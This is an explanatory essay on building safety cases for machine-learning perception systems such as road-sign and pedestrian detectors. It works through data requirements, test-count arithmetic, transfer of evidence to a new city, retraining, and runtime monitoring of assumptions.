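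Burton and Herd concluded that a convincing safety case may be possible if the environment is uncertain but engineers understand the system well, or if the system is opaque but its task is simple and well defined. If the environment, the task and the system are all highly uncertain, they considered a convincing case inconceivable with the methods of 2023.

### What the data must satisfy

AMLAS, a method from the University of York, addresses some of these doubts by setting requirements for data. According to *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), the data should be relevant to the place of use, complete in the conditions they cover, accurately labelled and balanced between classes. A developer who reuses an existing dataset has to argue separately that it suits the new use.

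The worked example is a road-sign detector for Britain that uses images from Germany. The camera is different but comparable, so the developers accept the images as relevant. They remove signs that do not occur on British roads. They also find too few images with heavy rain, so they add synthetic ones.

Removing German signs from the data does not add the missing British ones or reveal signs whose meaning changes. A red circle with the number 50 means 50 km/h in Germany and 50 mph in Britain, so the detector can read the sign correctly while the rest of the car applies the wrong limit. This is conditional shift for the car but not for the detector, so an argument about the detector alone would not cover it.

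Synthetic images of rain help more with a shortage of training data than with a shortage of evidence. Burton and Herd warn that synthetic images may not match the real environment closely enough, so the developer must also argue that they do. Real images of heavy rain would support that argument, but the developer lacks them.

The number of tests needed for complete coverage also grows quickly. Paterson and colleagues list four levels each for rain, fog and the angle of glare, and three each for ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign. That makes 1,728 combinations, some of them impossible. Bounding the error rate at 1% in each combination would take 300 tests without an error, or about 518,000 tests for each type of sign.

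They also suggest a kind of evidence that may be easier to reuse in a new city. Developers add more and more fog to the test images until the detector no longer meets its requirement. In an illustrative graph, this happens at a fog level of 0.5 on an artificial scale. Once someone has related that scale to real fog, a developer can compare the limit with the fog expected in another city. An average score from one city, by contrast, depends on how foggy that city was.

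### A pedestrian detector moves to a rainier city

Suppose a pedestrian detector has operated in city A, where 5% of encounters with pedestrians happen in rain. Its owner wants to use it in city B, where 40% do. The detector misses a pedestrian if it fails to report them in time for the car to stop. It had no misses in 20,000 recorded encounters in city A, 1,000 of them in rain.

The claim is that in city B, in rain of up to 10 mm an hour, the detector misses at most one pedestrian in 1,000. The main environmental assumption is that dry encounters are no harder in B than in A. The owner doesn't want to assume the same about rain, because B's rain is heavier and more pedestrians there carry umbrellas.

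If rain were the same in both cities, applying Bishop and Povyakalo's method to the record would give an upper bound of 1.2 in 1,000 on the miss rate in B. Another 200 clean encounters in rain would lower the bound to the target. If rain may differ between the cities, the 1,000 rainy encounters from A don't count, and the owner needs 1,200 clean ones from B. The bound is then 0.4 × 3/1,200, or one in 1,000, with 95% confidence. The owner can collect these encounters with a human driving and the detector running silently.

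Starting from scratch in B would take 3,000 clean encounters, 1,200 in rain and 1,800 in the dry, so the record from A saves a modest 1,800 tests. For a target of one in a million, the record could save 1.8 million tests, but only if it contained at least that many clean dry encounters.

| Part of the argument | What the owner asserts | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Context | At most 40% of encounters in B are in rain, and the rain stays below 10 mm an hour | A wetter winter, or heavier rain than the car's sensor reports |
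| Evidence | The detector missed nobody in 19,000 dry encounters in A and 1,200 rainy ones in B | Pedestrians whom the labellers also missed, or 1,200 encounters that all come from a few storms |
| Inference | Dry encounters in B are no harder than those in A | Darker clothing, different crossing habits, or reflections from streets that are still wet after the rain stops |

The last of these defeaters is easy to overlook because a weather log would list the street as dry. The owner could treat wet roads as a separate condition or collect some labelled encounters on them in B. If 300 encounters produced no misses, the miss rate there would probably be below 1%. A sample of that size would reveal a large difference between the cities but would not establish the target rate.

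A single miss in the rain tests would raise the total number of rainy encounters the owner needs to support the same claim from 1,200 to about 1,900. The owner could legitimately restart the count after a supposed fix only by also treating the repaired detector as a new one.

Some doubt remains even if all the tests go well. Suppose the owner is 97% sure that the dry record carries over. If the owner also treats the 95% statistical confidence as a degree of belief, they can guarantee only 92% confidence in the claim. This might be acceptable if radar provides a second chance to detect the pedestrian, but not if the car relies on this detector alone.

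### Numbers and judgement

The example gives a number for the miss rate and relies on judgement to decide whether the old record applies. People disagree about how much of such an argument should be quantified.

Dong and colleagues want developers to state the claims in a learned system's safety case as probabilities. Developers have to divide an acceptable risk for the whole system among its components, which they can't do with a claim like "the detector is robust". A probability of error on a random input, weighted by the operational profile, also changes with the environment, whereas a purely verbal claim can be left as it is when the system moves to a rainier city.

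Requiring a set number of operating hours can also keep an assessor from giving too much credit for good engineering. In Ladkin's story, a customer asks for the sensor at the second safety level because the supplier has been exceptionally careful since its failure. That level requires 3 million hours without a failure, and the supplier has half a million. A competitor with poorer records gets its product approved by following the prescribed development steps.

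Some methods combine confidence in every part of a safety case into a single score. Burton and Herd argue against this because most of the inputs are themselves judgements. Such a score can also hide the weakest part of the case. An overall confidence of 90% might reflect small doubts in many places or one serious doubt about rain, and the owner needs to know which in order to reduce the doubt.

Assuring the navigation software for Ariane 5 required a calculation rather than a probability estimate. Asking for the highest value the velocity variable could reach on the new flight path would have led engineers to that calculation and exposed the error. An engineer could instead have estimated that the software was 99% likely to work on the new rocket, and the software's record would have made that estimate sound cautious.

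It therefore seems best to check assumptions directly where possible and to use statistics where failures can be counted. For other assumptions, such as that B's dry streets are like A's, stating a probability is useful because others can challenge it. Conservative Bayesian inference can then show how much the conclusion depends on that probability. But the reasons for the probability should appear next to it, because a reviewer can't assess a figure such as 97% without them.

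### When the model is retrained

The owner may decide to retrain the detector on images of B's rain. This creates a new model, and the clean record belongs to the old one. Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues, in *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, propose a way to avoid repeating the whole safety case:

1. Before launch, go through the safety case and find each assumption about the environment or system whose failure would undermine it. Build a monitor for each one.
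2. When a monitor raises an alarm, have people assess which parts of the case are affected. They may restrict the system's use, retrain the model or revise only the argument.
3. If they retrain, choose a method that changes as little as possible, such as keeping most of the network's layers fixed. Then reassess only the affected parts, and update the monitors.

In one of their examples, a classifier has an accuracy of 0.87, and its safety case assumes that it encounters a certain type of object once every ten hours. It would therefore misclassify one about every 77 hours. If encounters became three times as common, it would misclassify one about every 26 hours, even with the same accuracy. Their monitor counts how often the classifier reports the object. But if the classifier starts to miss the object, it will report it less often, which could hide a rise in encounters.

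Evidence about the data often remains valid after retraining. If reviewers have checked the labels on A's images, they don't need to check them again. Evidence about the model's behaviour usually has to be collected again, because changing even a few layers can change the output for any image. The pedestrian detector's owner would have to rerun all 19,000 dry encounters. This takes little work if the owner kept the camera recordings, since a new detector can process the same images, but the results would not be valid for any recordings used in the retraining. Crash records are much harder to renew, because nobody can replay a million miles of traffic and see how other drivers would have reacted to the new model.

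Picardi and colleagues acknowledge that they have no strategy yet for partly reassessing a model that learns in stages. They also lack guidance on when to collect more data and when to restrict the system instead. Their proposal is more convincing as a way to detect when a safety case needs attention than as a way to save work afterwards.

### Linking claims to live measurements

UL 4600 already calls for measurable indicators in a safety case, so that developers can use operating data to detect when a claim no longer holds. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) also proposes writing the assumptions in a form that software can check. Each learned component would have a contract that lists conditions such as sensor quality, weather and response time, along with the properties its output should have. Developers would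 update the contract as the model, its training data, its operating domain and the evidence from use change, and would keep each version.

Under this proposal, a pedestrian detector would report each detection with its uncertainty, the evidence for it and the conditions under which it should be reliable. If those conditions did not hold, the detector would report "unknown" or a degraded status, and a simpler, verified controller could take over. Language models could help draft the contracts, but Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues want independent checks on anything the models produce. The paper is a research agenda and does not test the approach on a working system.

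The pedestrian example shows how such a link could work. The claim depends on rain making up at most 40% of encounters, because the owner tested only 1,200 rainy ones. If the share rose to 60% over a wet winter, the bound would rise to 1.5 in 1,000, and the safety case would no longer support the claim. The software could flag this even if the system had not missed a pedestrian. The owner could then restore the bound by limiting driving in rain or testing another 600 rainy encounters.

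The same approach would not work for an assumption that nobody wrote down. A monitor for falling rain would not detect reflections from wet streets, so the owner would still need to label some randomly chosen encounters.

Detecting a broken assumption is also of little use without a safe response. Ariane 5's software detected that the velocity value was out of range, but its specification required the computer to shut down after any such error, on the assumption that the cause was a random hardware fault and the backup would still work. Lions recommended that sensors keep sending their best estimate instead. A car that leaves its permitted conditions in heavy rain has a similar problem. Stopping suddenly may be dangerous, and switching to a verified controller may not help if it depends on the same wet camera. The owner therefore needs evidence that the fallback works in the conditions that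 trigger it, which a record from dry streets cannot provide.
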